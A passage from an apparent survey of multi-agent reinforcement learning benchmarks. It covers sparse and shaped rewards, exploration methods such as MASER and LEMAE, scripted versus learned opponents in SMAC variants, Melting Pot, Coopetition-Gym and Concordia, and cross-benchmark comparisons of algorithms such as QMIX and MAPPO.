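The sparse reward gave the agent 1 for a win and −1 otherwise, and the denser reward added 0.1 for each item it collected. The researchers compared Backplay with ordinary training from the beginning of the game and with training from random points in the recording. They did five training runs with each method.

With the sparse reward, only Backplay learned to win from the start of the game. Records of the ordinary agent's actions show that it stopped using the bomb. Backplay was still far ahead when the reward for items was added, although one of its five runs went worse than the others. Collecting items may encourage an agent to open walls, but it doesn't teach the agent to fight.

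The order of the starting points mattered too. Starting from random points in the recording worked almost as well as Backplay in simpler mazes, but not in Pommerman. Backplay also worked when the recording followed the runner-up instead of the winner, though results varied more between runs.

Agents trained on 100 boards with the sparse reward won at least 80% of games on about half of those boards. On ten new boards, they won 416 of 1,000 games. The win rate varied from 18% to 85% between boards, so the agents had learned something general about the game, but their success still depended heavily on the layout.

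With Backplay, a poor demonstration can keep the agent near a bad route early in training, and one recording helps little if the task starts somewhere different each time. Moving the starting point back too quickly also harms learning. These experiments used a single learner against fixed opponents, so they did not test whether the method helps several learners find a joint strategy.

### Foraging and warehouse robots

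Pommerman mixes exploration with combat. Papoudakis and colleagues released two simpler environments, Level-Based Foraging and the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), because they thought multi-agent benchmarks tested exploration too little.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and food item has a level and starts in a random place. At each step, an agent can stand still, move in one of four directions or try to pick up food next to it. A pickup succeeds if the levels of the agents trying at that moment add up to at least the level of the food. The agents may see the whole grid or only nearby squares.

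Each agent that takes part in a pickup receives

(food level × agent's level) / (total level of all food × total level of the agents taking part)

Suppose the grid holds two items, of levels 3 and 2, and agents of levels 1 and 2 pick up the level-3 item together. The level-1 agent receives 3 × 1 / (5 × 3) = 0.2 and the level-2 agent receives 0.4. The level-2 item is worth 0.4, so a team that collects everything earns 1 in total. In this version, agents can prefer small items that they can collect alone. A cooperative version removes that option by giving every item a level that only the whole team can match.

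Grid size can matter more than the need for cooperation. Papoudakis and colleagues tested independent Q-learning with a reward shared by all agents. It scored a perfect 1 on an 8 by 8 grid where every pickup required both agents. On a 15 by 15 grid with three agents and five items, it scored 0.17, even though some items may have needed only one agent.

RWARE gives rewards less often. Robots in a grid warehouse must find requested shelves and take them to a goal. Each robot can turn left or right, move forward, and load or unload a shelf. By default, it sees only the 3 by 3 area around it. It can drive under shelves when empty but must use the corridors when carrying one.

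Delivering a requested shelf earns 1 point, and the program then requests another at random. Before the robot can collect its next shelf, it has to return the delivered one to an empty storage space, which earns nothing. An episode lasts 500 steps. By default, there are as many requests as robots; a hard version halves the number of requests and an easy version doubles it.

A robot can make a delivery alone, so additional robots make the first reward more likely. In the smallest warehouse, independent actor-critic agents scored 8.18 with two robots and 26.34 with four, though the four-robot task was also easier because it had twice as many requests. The score with four robots fell to 6.54 in a warehouse about twice as large.

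The robots can still hinder one another by blocking narrow corridors, and a robot that learns early can fulfil most of the requests before the others discover how to earn any reward. Christianos and colleagues saw such differences in learning speed among independent learners. In the larger of these two warehouses, sharing experience raised the average number of deliveries made by four robots from 13.75 to 23.96.

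### What "sparse" means in StarCraft

Researchers who study exploration replace SMAC's dense default reward, but "sparse StarCraft" can refer to at least three different rewards.

*MASER* (2022) removes the reward for damage but keeps 10 points for each enemy killed, −5 for each ally lost and 200 for a win. Later work calls this semi-sparse. Christianos and colleagues give 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, with no reward before the end. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a fully sparse reward, which the team receives only when it has eliminated every enemy.

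The table applies the three rules to the map 3m, where three Marines fight three others. The values for MASER are before any scaling.

| Result of the battle | MASER | Win or loss | Fully sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and loses one ally | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| Kills two enemies, then loses everyone | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Kills nobody and loses everyone | −15 | −1 | 0 |
| Runs away until time is up | 0 | about 0 | 0 |

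MASER's reward distinguishes a narrow defeat from a complete one, so a team can improve before its first win. The win-or-loss reward treats all defeats alike and makes running away better than losing, and the agents trained by Christianos and colleagues learned to run away. The fully sparse reward removes that incentive but provides no information until the first win.

Two studies got opposite results for QMIX on 3m with rewards that could both be called sparse. QMIX learned the task with MASER's "sparse" reward, but its average return was exactly 0 with the win-or-loss reward, which means it had not learned to win. The studies also trained their agents differently, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in results.

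Even "dense" can vary. The dense reward that *MASER* lists as conventional includes the penalty for lost allies, which SMAC's default leaves out.

### Extra rewards and how they mislead

Reward shaping adds rewards for events that the designer expects to lead towards the goal. This gives agents something to learn from early on, but it can also change which behavior gets the most reward, as Resnick and colleagues warn in *Backplay*.

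The reward for moving around in Pommerman gives an agent 0.001 whenever it steps onto a square that is not among the last 30 it visited. An agent that walked around a loop of more than 30 squares for all 800 steps could earn up to 0.8 without ever attacking, nearly as much as the 1 point for winning.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safer form of shaping in 1999. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), and the agent receives

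γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when it moves from s to s′. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and take γ = 1 for simplicity. An agent that moves from ten squares away to seven earns 3 points, but loses them if it goes back. Walking in a loop earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form don't change which policies are best. A badly chosen score can still slow learning down, for example by drawing agents into a dead end close to the goal.

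Intrinsic rewards come from the learning algorithm instead of the task's designer. A common kind rewards agents for reaching states they have rarely visited. This requires no knowledge of the goal, but most new states may be irrelevant to it. The problem grows with the number of agents. In a room of 100 squares, one agent has 100 possible positions, two have 10,000 combinations and three have a million, so a team can keep finding new combinations for a long time without making progress.

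MASER bases its intrinsic reward on subgoals. To choose an agent's subgoal, it searches stored episodes for the observation with the highest estimated value, averaging the agent's own estimate with the team's. It penalises the agent at every step according to the distance between its current observation and the subgoal. This distance is small if the two observations call for similar actions, even when they look different.

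With its semi-sparse reward, *MASER* reports clearly better results than the other algorithms on three maps, including 2s3z. Subgoals chosen at random did worse. However, the method depends on its value estimates, which contain little information if the team has never received a reward. In that case, the "best" observation may be arbitrary. MASER's reward for killing an enemy reduces this problem because agents can earn it long before they can win.

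### Asking a language model for the key states

A language model can often identify the important steps in a task from its description, and Qu and colleagues use this ability in an algorithm called LEMAE. One of their test tasks, Pass, has two rooms separated by a door, with a hidden switch in each. The door is open only while an agent stands on a switch, and both agents have to get from the left room to the right one. One agent must therefore hold the door open while the other goes through, and the second must then hold it open from the far side for the first.

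LEMAE works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and of the numbers that make up a state. It names the key states and writes a short program to recognise each one.
2. During training, these programs mark the key states in recorded episodes.
3. The agents receive an intrinsic reward whenever they get closer to the next key state. The distance counts only the numbers that the recognising program uses.
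4. A tree stores the orders in which agents have reached key states. Agents explore more randomly where the tree has few branches, and after the first success the algorithm removes branches that don't lead there.

The model needs fewer than three calls per task because the programs it writes then recognise key states without further calls. Recognising a key state is also easier than specifying one. In Pass, for example, the model can write a program that checks whether the door is open without having the switches' locations.

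Qu and colleagues explain the benefit with a random walk. An agent trying to move N squares to the right steps right with probability p and left otherwise, so it needs N / (2p − 1) steps on average. Suppose every square on the way is a key state, and the agent always steps right when it is behind the furthest key state it has reached. For N = 10 and p = 0.6, the average falls from 50 steps to 26. Real agents don't learn this perfectly, but the example shows why keeping earlier progress helps.

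The table compares LEMAE with CMAE, which chooses its goals by curiosity. It gives the average number of steps, in thousands, before the agents first completed each task.

| Task | CMAE | LEMAE |
|---|---|---|
| Push-Box | 972 | 159 |
| Pass | 2,115 | 153 |
| Secret-Room | 1,449 | 317 |
| Large-Pass | more than 3,000 | 447 |

In Pass, CMAE's agents spent much of their time searching the left room, while LEMAE's agents stayed close to the successful route. LEMAE did better partly because it receives a description of the task, which CMAE does not. But other methods that gave a language model the same information also did worse than LEMAE, so how an algorithm uses the description matters too.

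With the fully sparse StarCraft reward, LEMAE matched, and sometimes beat, QMIX trained with the original dense reward. But it depends on good key states. On 3s_vs_5z, its win rate fell from 83% to 57% when the researchers removed half of the key states at random, and to 66% when they doubled the number by adding irrelevant ones. On MMM2, either change lowered the win rate from 89% to 79%.

StarCraft and the room tasks are well known, so the language model could have seen descriptions of them in its training data. LEMAE also did well on River, a new task the researchers created to rule this out. The main experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, so they don't show how well current models would choose key states.

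### Tasks that last tens of thousands of steps

Most of these tasks end within a few hundred steps. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) introduced two environments in which a successful run takes tens of thousands of steps. Agents explore a world that changes from game to game, gather materials, make tools and fight increasingly dangerous enemies on nine levels. They earn points the first time each of them completes an achievement, such as making a stone pickaxe.

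Craftax-MA is a multi-agent version of Craftax, an existing game for one agent. Since a single player can finish the original, the researchers also built Craftax-Coop, which gives three agents different abilities:

- The Miner digs for stone and ore, and only the Miner can make pickaxes and torches.
- The Forager supplies food and water.
- The Warrior fights best and makes the stronger swords.

Agents can request materials from one another and trade over any distance. To make a stone sword, for example, the Warrior has to get stone from the Miner.

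In Craftax-MA, rewards are frequent at first, because the early achievements are easy, and become rare as the agents go deeper. MAPPO earned less than 15% of the maximum reward after a billion steps. Part of the difficulty is unrelated to teamwork, since the best agent on the single-player game averaged only 18%.

When all agents shared every reward, the average score fell as the team grew. It fell less when each agent received only its own rewards, which suggests that agents had trouble telling which of them had earned a shared reward. Larger teams also collected less food, water and stone per agent, so competition for resources probably contributed to the decline.

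In Craftax-Coop, most trained agents died of hunger or thirst. The harm from neglecting food appears many steps later, so Al Omari and colleagues added 0.1 points for every unit of food or water gained and subtracted 0.1 for every unit lost. Agents can't profit by repeatedly eating and getting hungry again, because each loss cancels an earlier gain. Scores rose noticeably, so the delay before the harm appeared had been a large part of the problem.

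Longer training helped much less than the extra reward. When the researchers extended MAPPO's training without that reward from one billion steps to five billion, its score rose by only 2% of the maximum, and agents still reached the third of the nine levels in less than 2% of episodes. MAPPO's agents traded more and made more stone swords than those trained with the other two algorithms, yet they finished with the lowest score. They had learned part of the cooperation that the game requires, but not how to survive long enough to benefit from it.

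## Who plays the other side: scripted opponents, self-play and unfamiliar partners

A score in object transport depends only on the pair of agents and the layout, but in a competitive or mixed task it also depends on the other players, so it means little unless researchers identify them. For example, Skynet's win rate in Pommerman fell sharply when one rule of its scripted opponents changed.

### Predator-prey and the adversary task

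*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) made two of the particle tasks early benchmarks for agents with mixed interests.

In predator-prey, three predators chase a faster prey around two obstacles. When a predator touches the prey, the predators share a reward and the prey loses points. The prey also loses points for leaving the area, since it could otherwise run away.

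In the adversary task, two allies know which of two landmarks is the goal, but their adversary doesn't. The allies get more reward when one of them is close to the goal and the adversary is far from it. If both move to the goal, they reveal it, so they need to cover both landmarks.

MADDPG, the algorithm in the 2017 paper, gives each agent its own critic, so agents with opposing rewards can train together. During training, each critic receives the actions of all agents. Given those actions, the next state does not depend on the policies that produced them, which reduces the moving target problem.

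Lowe, Wu and colleagues warn that an agent may still do well by overfitting to its competitors, then fail when they change strategy. To counter this, they train several policies per agent and pick one at random for each episode. With three policies each, the four agents in predator-prey can meet in 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so a strategy that works in only one combination earns less reward.

Later studies often simplified these tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues first trained all agents with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes, then froze the prey and the adversary and used nine algorithms to train agents against them. As with SMAC's scripted army, this made both tasks cooperative, and the scores depended on the particular prey or adversary used. QMIX had the highest return in predator-prey (31.2, against 19.4 for IPPO), while IPPO had the highest in the adversary task (12.2, against 9.7 for QMIX).

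Other studies train the opponent but report only one team's return. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) trains an adversary with PPO and measures the total reward of the three agents that cooperate against it. If an adversary learns alongside the team, a higher total may mean the team has improved or the adversary has learned badly. Testing every team against the same set of saved adversaries would distinguish these explanations.

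### What SMAC's enemy actually does

SMAC's enemy is supposed to be the game's built-in AI at a "very difficult" level. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), whose paper *SMAClite* presents a copy of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II, checked this because the enemy's behavior looked very simple. On three SMAC maps, they let agents act at random and changed only the difficulty level. The rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. They then removed the AI player from the game, and the rewards still did not change.

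The enemy units follow a single order in the map file to march to a set point, usually where the learners start, and attack whatever they meet on the way. The difficulty level therefore has no effect on these maps, and a study that raises it may not be making the enemy any stronger.

Agents can exploit such a simple enemy. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from 3s5z_vs_3s6z. When the learners hide at the start, some enemy Zealots reach the learners' starting point, find nobody there and get stuck. The learners can then attack the enemies one by one and win without learning to fight the whole army.

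### SMAC-Hard: changing the script

Deng and colleagues tested QMIX and MAPPO against two enemy scripts on 10m_vs_11m, where ten Marines face eleven. Enemies attacked the nearest Marine under one script and the weakest under the other. Both algorithms learned to win all or nearly all battles against either script alone within 2 million steps. When one of the two scripts was chosen at random for each battle, QMIX won only 36.9% of battles and MAPPO won 39.4%.

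The two scripts require opposite responses. If the enemies attack the nearest Marine, a wounded Marine should retreat behind the others. If they attack the weakest, a wounded Marine can step forward and draw their fire while the others shoot. In the mixed version, the team first has to find out which script it is facing.

SMAC-Hard applies this idea to 23 maps. Researchers can edit the enemy's scripts, set the probability of each one, or let a second learning team control the enemy. Deng and colleagues trained one group of agents against mixed scripts and another only against SMAC's default enemy, for 10 million steps each. They then tested both groups against the mixed scripts. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the 23 maps. HAPPO is a variant of MAPPO in which agents update their policies one after another.

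| Algorithm | Trained against mixed scripts | Trained against the default enemy only |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 57.9 | 12.1 |
| MAPPO | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| HAPPO | 36.9 | 4.6 |
| QPLEX | 33.3 | 7.9 |

On 12 of the 23 maps, all four algorithms scored zero after training against the default enemy. On eight of those 12 maps, at least one algorithm won more than half of its battles after training against the mixed scripts. Unfamiliarity with the enemy was therefore a large part of the problem, not just the strength of the new scripts.

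QMIX and MAPPO have similar averages but differ greatly on individual maps. After training against mixed scripts, MAPPO won 87% of battles on 2s3z and QMIX won 41%. On MMM, QMIX won 99% and MAPPO won 33%.

On maps where three Stalkers face Zealots, some agents trained against the default enemy still won a fair share of battles against the new scripts. MAPPO's win rate rose from 41% against three Zealots to 54% against five. Deng and colleagues suggest that aggressive attacks can beat three Zealots, while agents facing five must learn proper kiting, which works against many scripts. QPLEX followed the same pattern, but QMIX did best against four Zealots, and HAPPO never won against four or five.

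Changing the opponent's script can also make an easy map almost impossible. On 2m_vs_1z, two Marines fight one Zealot. The default Zealot turns towards whichever Marine is shooting, so the Marines can take turns distracting it. The SMAC-Hard Zealot keeps chasing the same Marine, which has to run continuously while the other shoots. None of the algorithms won a battle against this Zealot.

In *MARPO*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) later used SMAC-Hard to test a new algorithm, which learned from less experience than MAPPO on this and other benchmarks.

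### Why the mix of opponents matters

Adding opponents makes a test broader, but the researchers then have to decide how often each one appears. Suppose team A beats team B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If 80% of A's opponents are B and 20% are C, A wins

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of its games. With the shares reversed, A wins 26%, although its policy is the same.

**Ratings** reduce such results to one number per player. In the Elo system, used in chess, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should win with probability

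1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If B and C have equal Elo ratings, a 74% win rate against them puts A about 182 points above them, and a 26% win rate puts it about 182 points below. If all three teams play each other equally often, they end up with the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning in every game, although the true chances are 90% or 10%. Elo ratings work well when strong teams beat weak ones fairly consistently, but they can't represent a cycle like this one, in which each team usually beats one opponent and loses to the other.

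**Exploitability** measures how much worse a policy does against its most damaging opponent than perfect play would do. A, B and C each win only 10% of games against the policy that beats them. A player that picks one of the three at random before each game wins 50% against any of them. With only these three policies available, no player can guarantee more than 50%, so each single policy has an exploitability of 40 percentage points and the random mixture has an exploitability of zero. Exploitability doesn't depend on how often each opponent appears.

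In a game as complex as StarCraft, researchers can't calculate which opponent would beat a given policy most badly. They can train a new agent specifically to beat that policy, but its results give only a lower limit on how badly the policy can lose, since a better-trained opponent might beat it by more.

**Cross-play** pairs agents from separate training runs. A full table of results between A, B and C would show the cycle that an average hides. In cooperative games, cross-play shows whether agents depend on conventions that partners from other runs haven't learned, as many agents in OvercookedV2 did.

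### Self-play and pools of past opponents

Self-play needs no hand-written opponent. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common form in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other learns to beat it, and then the roles swap. The learner may specialise in beating the latest opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. In the example with three teams, it could move from A to C to B and back to A, beating its previous version 90% of the time at every step but making no overall progress.

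Fictitious self-play reduces this risk by training the learner against a mixture of past policies. Many of these are too weak to teach it much, so a prioritised version chooses the harder ones more often. If it chose opponents in proportion to how often they beat the learner, one that wins 50% of games would appear five times as often as one that wins 10%.

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained an agent for a robot competition against a pool of up to 25 frozen opponents. A new player joined the pool every 1,000 episodes, replacing a random one once the pool was full. The final agent's pool started with the organisers' standard player and eight saved versions for each of three playing styles. The paper reports that training against the standard player alone produced a policy that worked only against that player.

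*SLICR* (2026) brings such a pool to SMAC-Hard. It trains enemy teams, freezes them and uses them as opponents in place of hand-written scripts.

### StarCraft+: learning teams on both sides

*StarCraft+* replaces SMAC's scripted enemy with teams trained by multi-agent algorithms. To make battles fair, it places the teams symmetrically and gives both the same view of the battlefield. It also penalises both teams for a draw, so neither benefits from avoiding the fight.

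In the first set of experiments, both teams kept learning for 10 million steps. Each of eight algorithms, including QMIX, VDN, COMA and IQL, played against itself and every other algorithm in seven scenarios with equal armies. DOP, an actor-critic method whose critic combines a separate value for each agent, led in four scenarios for most of the training, and QMIX led in two.

When both sides learn, a win rate measures only relative strength, so it won't change if both teams improve equally fast. QMIX, VDN and QPLEX won more often as training continued, while several methods that adjust policies directly won less often. Since these algorithms were playing one another, part of the first group's gain may reflect the second group's decline.

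One extra Marine mattered more than the choice of algorithm. COMA had been the weakest in the equal battles, but when it controlled six Marines against five, it beat every other algorithm almost every time. On SMAC's version of this map, QMIX had won 70% of battles with five Marines against six scripted ones. The rewards and training conditions differ, but the contrast suggests that much of QMIX's win rate depended on the script's weaknesses.

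In a second set of experiments, each algorithm trained for 2 million steps against nine frozen opponents: eight trained teams and the scripted enemy. The program chose one at random for each battle. Results were steadier because the opponents no longer changed, and DOP's average win rate across ten scenarios reached about 80%. With five Marines against six, however, no algorithm won more than half of its battles.

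*StarCraft+* then tested whether these forms of training produced stronger teams. Teams trained against learning opponents or the frozen pool played teams trained only against the script, and won more often. Teams trained against learning opponents did slightly better than those trained against the pool, but they may also have trained for longer, since *StarCraft+* recommends 10 million steps for learning opponents and 2 million for the pool.

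### Melting Pot: strangers with partly shared interests

In a StarCraft battle, an agent knows who its enemies are. In many games in Melting Pot, a benchmark that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, the other players could be useful partners or a threat. According to *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Melting Pot contains dozens of games that combine cooperation, competition and social norms, and agents see the games as images of a grid.

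Many of these games are social dilemmas. In Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean, but agents get no reward for cleaning it. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents pick too many, so everyone loses if each takes as much as possible.

Melting Pot separates the rules of a game from the population that plays it. The agents under test, called focal agents, play with background agents they did not encounter in training. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode.

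Testing both modes prevents an agent from looking good just because it exploits generous partners. Suppose five agents each play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each of the others, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the background agents always cooperate.

| Focal policy | One visitor among four background agents | Four residents with one background agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 | 2 |
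| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The table shows a focal agent's average payoff per round. Defection scores higher than cooperation in visitor mode but lower in resident mode, where the defectors mostly meet one another. A visiting cooperator would score 0 against background agents that always defect, so the results also depend on which background agents are chosen.

### Coopetition-Gym: changing how much agents care about each other

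*Coopetition-Gym v1* makes the conflict adjustable. Its 20 environments model business relationships. Some cover trust and reputation, others collective work or returning favours. At each step, an agent chooses a single number, such as how much to invest in the partnership.

Each environment keeps its payoffs fixed but offers three ways to turn them into rewards. An agent can receive only its own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs, or a reward based on the whole group's result. The weight represents how much the agent depends on a partner.

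The prisoner's dilemma shows why this setting matters. Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus D times its partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 + 3D and defecting gives 5, so cooperating is better if D is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating gives 5D and defecting gives 1 + D, so cooperating is better if D is above 1/4. When D is above 2/3, cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does, and there is no longer a dilemma. An algorithm that learns to cooperate under these conditions hasn't necessarily learned to handle conflicting interests.

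*Coopetition-Gym v1* trained 16 algorithms in every environment with all three rewards, using seven random seeds. It compared them with policies calculated from game theory and with 101 constant policies, which each cooperate at a fixed level. The constant policies have a similar purpose to the open-loop agents in SMAC. If a constant policy does as well as a trained agent, the task doesn't require the agent to respond to its partner.

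The study found that some learned policies earned more than the game-theoretic reference policies by adapting their actions over time. This is possible because an equilibrium does not always give the best payoffs, as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma shows. With many agents, algorithms that learn a single fixed action for each situation sometimes broke down early in training, and the choice of reward affected whether this happened. A comparison that uses only one kind of reward could miss such failures.

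Four environments represent real relationships, including the Samsung–Sony partnership to make LCD screens and the Renault–Nissan alliance. *Coopetition-Gym v1* reports 82% to 98% agreement between these environments and the historical cases. This supports the choice of payoffs, but it doesn't show that the trained agents behave like real firms.

### Concordia: the same test for language-model agents

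The Concordia contest applied Melting Pot's approach to agents that communicate in ordinary language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report its results. Agents describe what they want to do in words, and a game master determines what happens. The contest, held at NeurIPS 2024, used five games:

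- In Haggling, fruit merchants negotiate prices.
- In Pub Coordination, friends with different preferences try to meet at the same pub, which may unexpectedly be closed.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike. A strike raises wages only if enough of them join.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

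Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams therefore competed on the code around the model, which handled things such as memory, calculations and instructions. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final tests used new scenarios and unfamiliar partners in both resident and visitor modes.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 was the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" supplied for comparison. The organisers ranked agents with Elo and three other methods. One of these, Copeland's method, counts how many rivals an agent beats in direct comparison, so A, B and C from the earlier example would tie. The same three agents came top under all four methods, so it is unlikely that they led only because of the rating method.

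Before the contest, the organisers labelled the skills they expected each game to require. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. These effects are hard to separate with so few games. Haggling, for example, is the only game without the persuasion label, so persuasion may look difficult partly because Haggling was easier.

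Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final tests. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the practice scenarios. They also found that some agents lost track of their goals, often because of limitations in the language model, Gemma 2. It is a small model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

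### Language models on the older games

Researchers have also tested language models on several of the older games by having them write programs that play. COMPASS writes programs for SMACv2, models in *CATArena* wrote Pommerman players, and Chirra and colleagues had models write programs to control the cooks in OvercookedV2. Deng and colleagues describe LLM-SMAC, in which a language model writes decision trees to control soldiers in SMAC. These four tests don't show how well a model would choose each move itself.

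SMAC-Hard uses a similar method to create its opponents. A language model plans strategies for both armies, and other model calls turn these plans into programs. After the programs have fought each other, another call reviews the battles and suggests improvements to both. Once the win rates settle, the researchers keep the enemy's program as a script for the benchmark. The scripts no longer change when learning agents face them.

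## How the choice of benchmark changes which algorithm looks best

Whether QMIX or MAA2C performs better depends on the task. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms, including these two, on 21 cooperative tasks. In Cooperative Pong, where two agents use paddles to keep a ball in play and each sees only its own half of the screen, QMIX scored 199.57 and MAA2C scored −0.33. On a 20-by-20 foraging grid with five agents, where a score of 1 means that the team collected everything, QMIX scored 0.01 and MAA2C scored 0.78.

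### Eleven algorithms on 21 tasks

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared cooperative algorithms on 21 tasks without opponents. They chose these tasks because researchers mostly compare such algorithms on SMAC and Google Research Football, where agents play short football scenes against scripted opponents. Those benchmarks partly test skills such as surviving attacks, which don't matter when everyone works together. The 21 tasks covered foraging, warehouse deliveries, Overcooked kitchens, the particle task Spread, three games that agents see as images, and Pressure Plate, in which agents stand on plates to unlock rooms.

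All algorithms trained for the same number of steps on each task, ranging from 5 million for the image games to 100 million for two of the kitchens. The researchers trained each algorithm five times and scored each run by the best policy it reached late in training. The table gives average scores for four algorithms. In Spread and Pressure Plate, all scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

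| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Pong | 199.57 | 197.78 | −0.33 | 13.22 |
| Foraging, 12 by 12, two agents | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Foraging, 20 by 20, five agents | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Smallest warehouse, four robots, few requests | 0.00 | 11.73 | 6.87 | 17.10 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 0.00 | 86.67 | 286.80 | 280.00 |
| Spread, eight agents | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,962 | −5,926 |
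| Pressure Plate, four agents | −211 | −652 | −282 | −136 |
| Pressure Plate, six agents | −3,462 | −5,184 | −547 | −494 |

The ranking of algorithms can change with team size even within one benchmark. With four agents in Pressure Plate, QMIX did slightly better than MAA2C, though this result is uncertain because MAA2C's runs varied widely. With six agents, QMIX did far worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that value decomposition tends to settle on poor policies as the number of agents grows.

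Training every algorithm for the same number of steps can favour off-policy algorithms such as QMIX and QPLEX, which store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. MAA2C and MAPPO are on-policy, so they learn only from fresh experience. MAA2C gets less out of 5 million steps of Pong than QMIX does, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. But short training can't be the whole explanation, because MAT-DEC is also on-policy and scored 200.00. In foraging, the equal training length if anything favoured QMIX, which still lost on the large grids.

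### Exploration methods away from StarCraft

The comparison included four algorithms that add intrinsic rewards to encourage exploration. EMC rewards curiosity, MASER sets subgoals, EOI rewards individuality, and CDS combines diversity with sharing useful experience. EMC, MASER and EOI mostly trailed the standard algorithms on the foraging and warehouse tasks. This was unexpected because those tasks have sparse rewards, and EMC and MASER had done well on SMAC with sparse rewards.

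Each of these methods adds its intrinsic reward to a standard algorithm, which allows a direct comparison with that algorithm. EOI scored lower than its base, MAA2C, on 17 of the 21 tasks. MASER scored lower than its base, QMIX, on nine tasks and higher on five. MASER and QMIX tied on the other seven, usually because both scored close to zero.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the weak results of EMC and MASER to their reliance on value estimates, which can be misleading when a team almost never earns a reward. However, MASER had the best score of any algorithm in Pressure Plate with four agents (−88), and CDS was among the leaders in Spread and the warehouse.

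The researchers ran all the algorithms with published or default settings, without retuning them for the new tasks, and report that preliminary tests had shown no significant differences. The study therefore measures how well existing versions transfer to new tasks, and tuning might have helped some of them. This matters most for algorithms such as EMC and MASER, whose designers had worked on StarCraft.

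Papadopoulos and colleagues report 75% confidence intervals. With five runs, the more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. Even at the 75% level, QPLEX's warehouse score of 11.73 has a margin of error of 10.81. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the reversal between Pong and the large foraging grid, but it could explain many smaller differences in the study.

### Nine algorithms in Edinburgh

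Papoudakis and colleagues had earlier compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, including five StarCraft maps. The table gives returns for six of them on six tasks that show the range of results, with the highest value in bold.

| Task | IQL | IPPO | MAA2C | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | −18.36 | −13.10 | −10.71 | **−10.68** | −15.95 | −11.56 |
| Spread | −132.63 | −133.86 | −129.90 | −133.54 | −131.03 | **−126.62** |
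| StarCraft, MMM2 | 13.69 | 11.37 | 10.37 | 17.78 | **18.49** | 18.40 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | **21.15** | 19.36 | 6.68 | 18.17 | 19.03 | 16.04 |
| Foraging, 15 by 15, four agents, three items | 0.54 | 0.98 | **1.00** | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Smallest warehouse, four robots | 0.72 | 31.82 | 32.50 | **49.42** | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Five algorithms lead in these six tasks, although some leads are tiny. Value decomposition is strong on several StarCraft maps and in Spread. Actor-critic methods, with or without a centralised critic, do much better on large foraging grids and in the warehouse. IQL's return on 3s_vs_5z exceeds the intended maximum of about 20, possibly because of the bug that could reward SMAC's learners when enemies healed, so its lead there may not reflect better fighting.

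Centralised critics helped most where agents blocked one another and couldn't see enough to avoid it. In the smallest warehouse, MAPPO scored 55% more than IPPO, which has no centralised critic, when there were four robots, but only 5% more when there were two. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that two robots rarely get stuck in the narrow passages, so they need less coordination.

On some tasks, all the algorithms scored about the same. In the penalty game, two agents repeatedly choose among three actions for 25 rounds. They earn 10 points per round if they coordinate on one of two good combinations and 2 points for a safe one, but two other combinations carry a penalty. Without the penalty, all nine algorithms scored about 250. With a penalty of 25 points, all nine settled on the safe combination and scored about 50. A benchmark made up of such games would show that the task is hard but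 could not rank the algorithms.

### Where the two studies disagree

Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs fairly frequent rewards, because neither VDN nor QMIX learned anything in the warehouse. Papadopoulos and colleagues dispute this, pointing to sparse-reward tasks that value decomposition did learn, including some foraging grids and the smallest warehouse with four robots.

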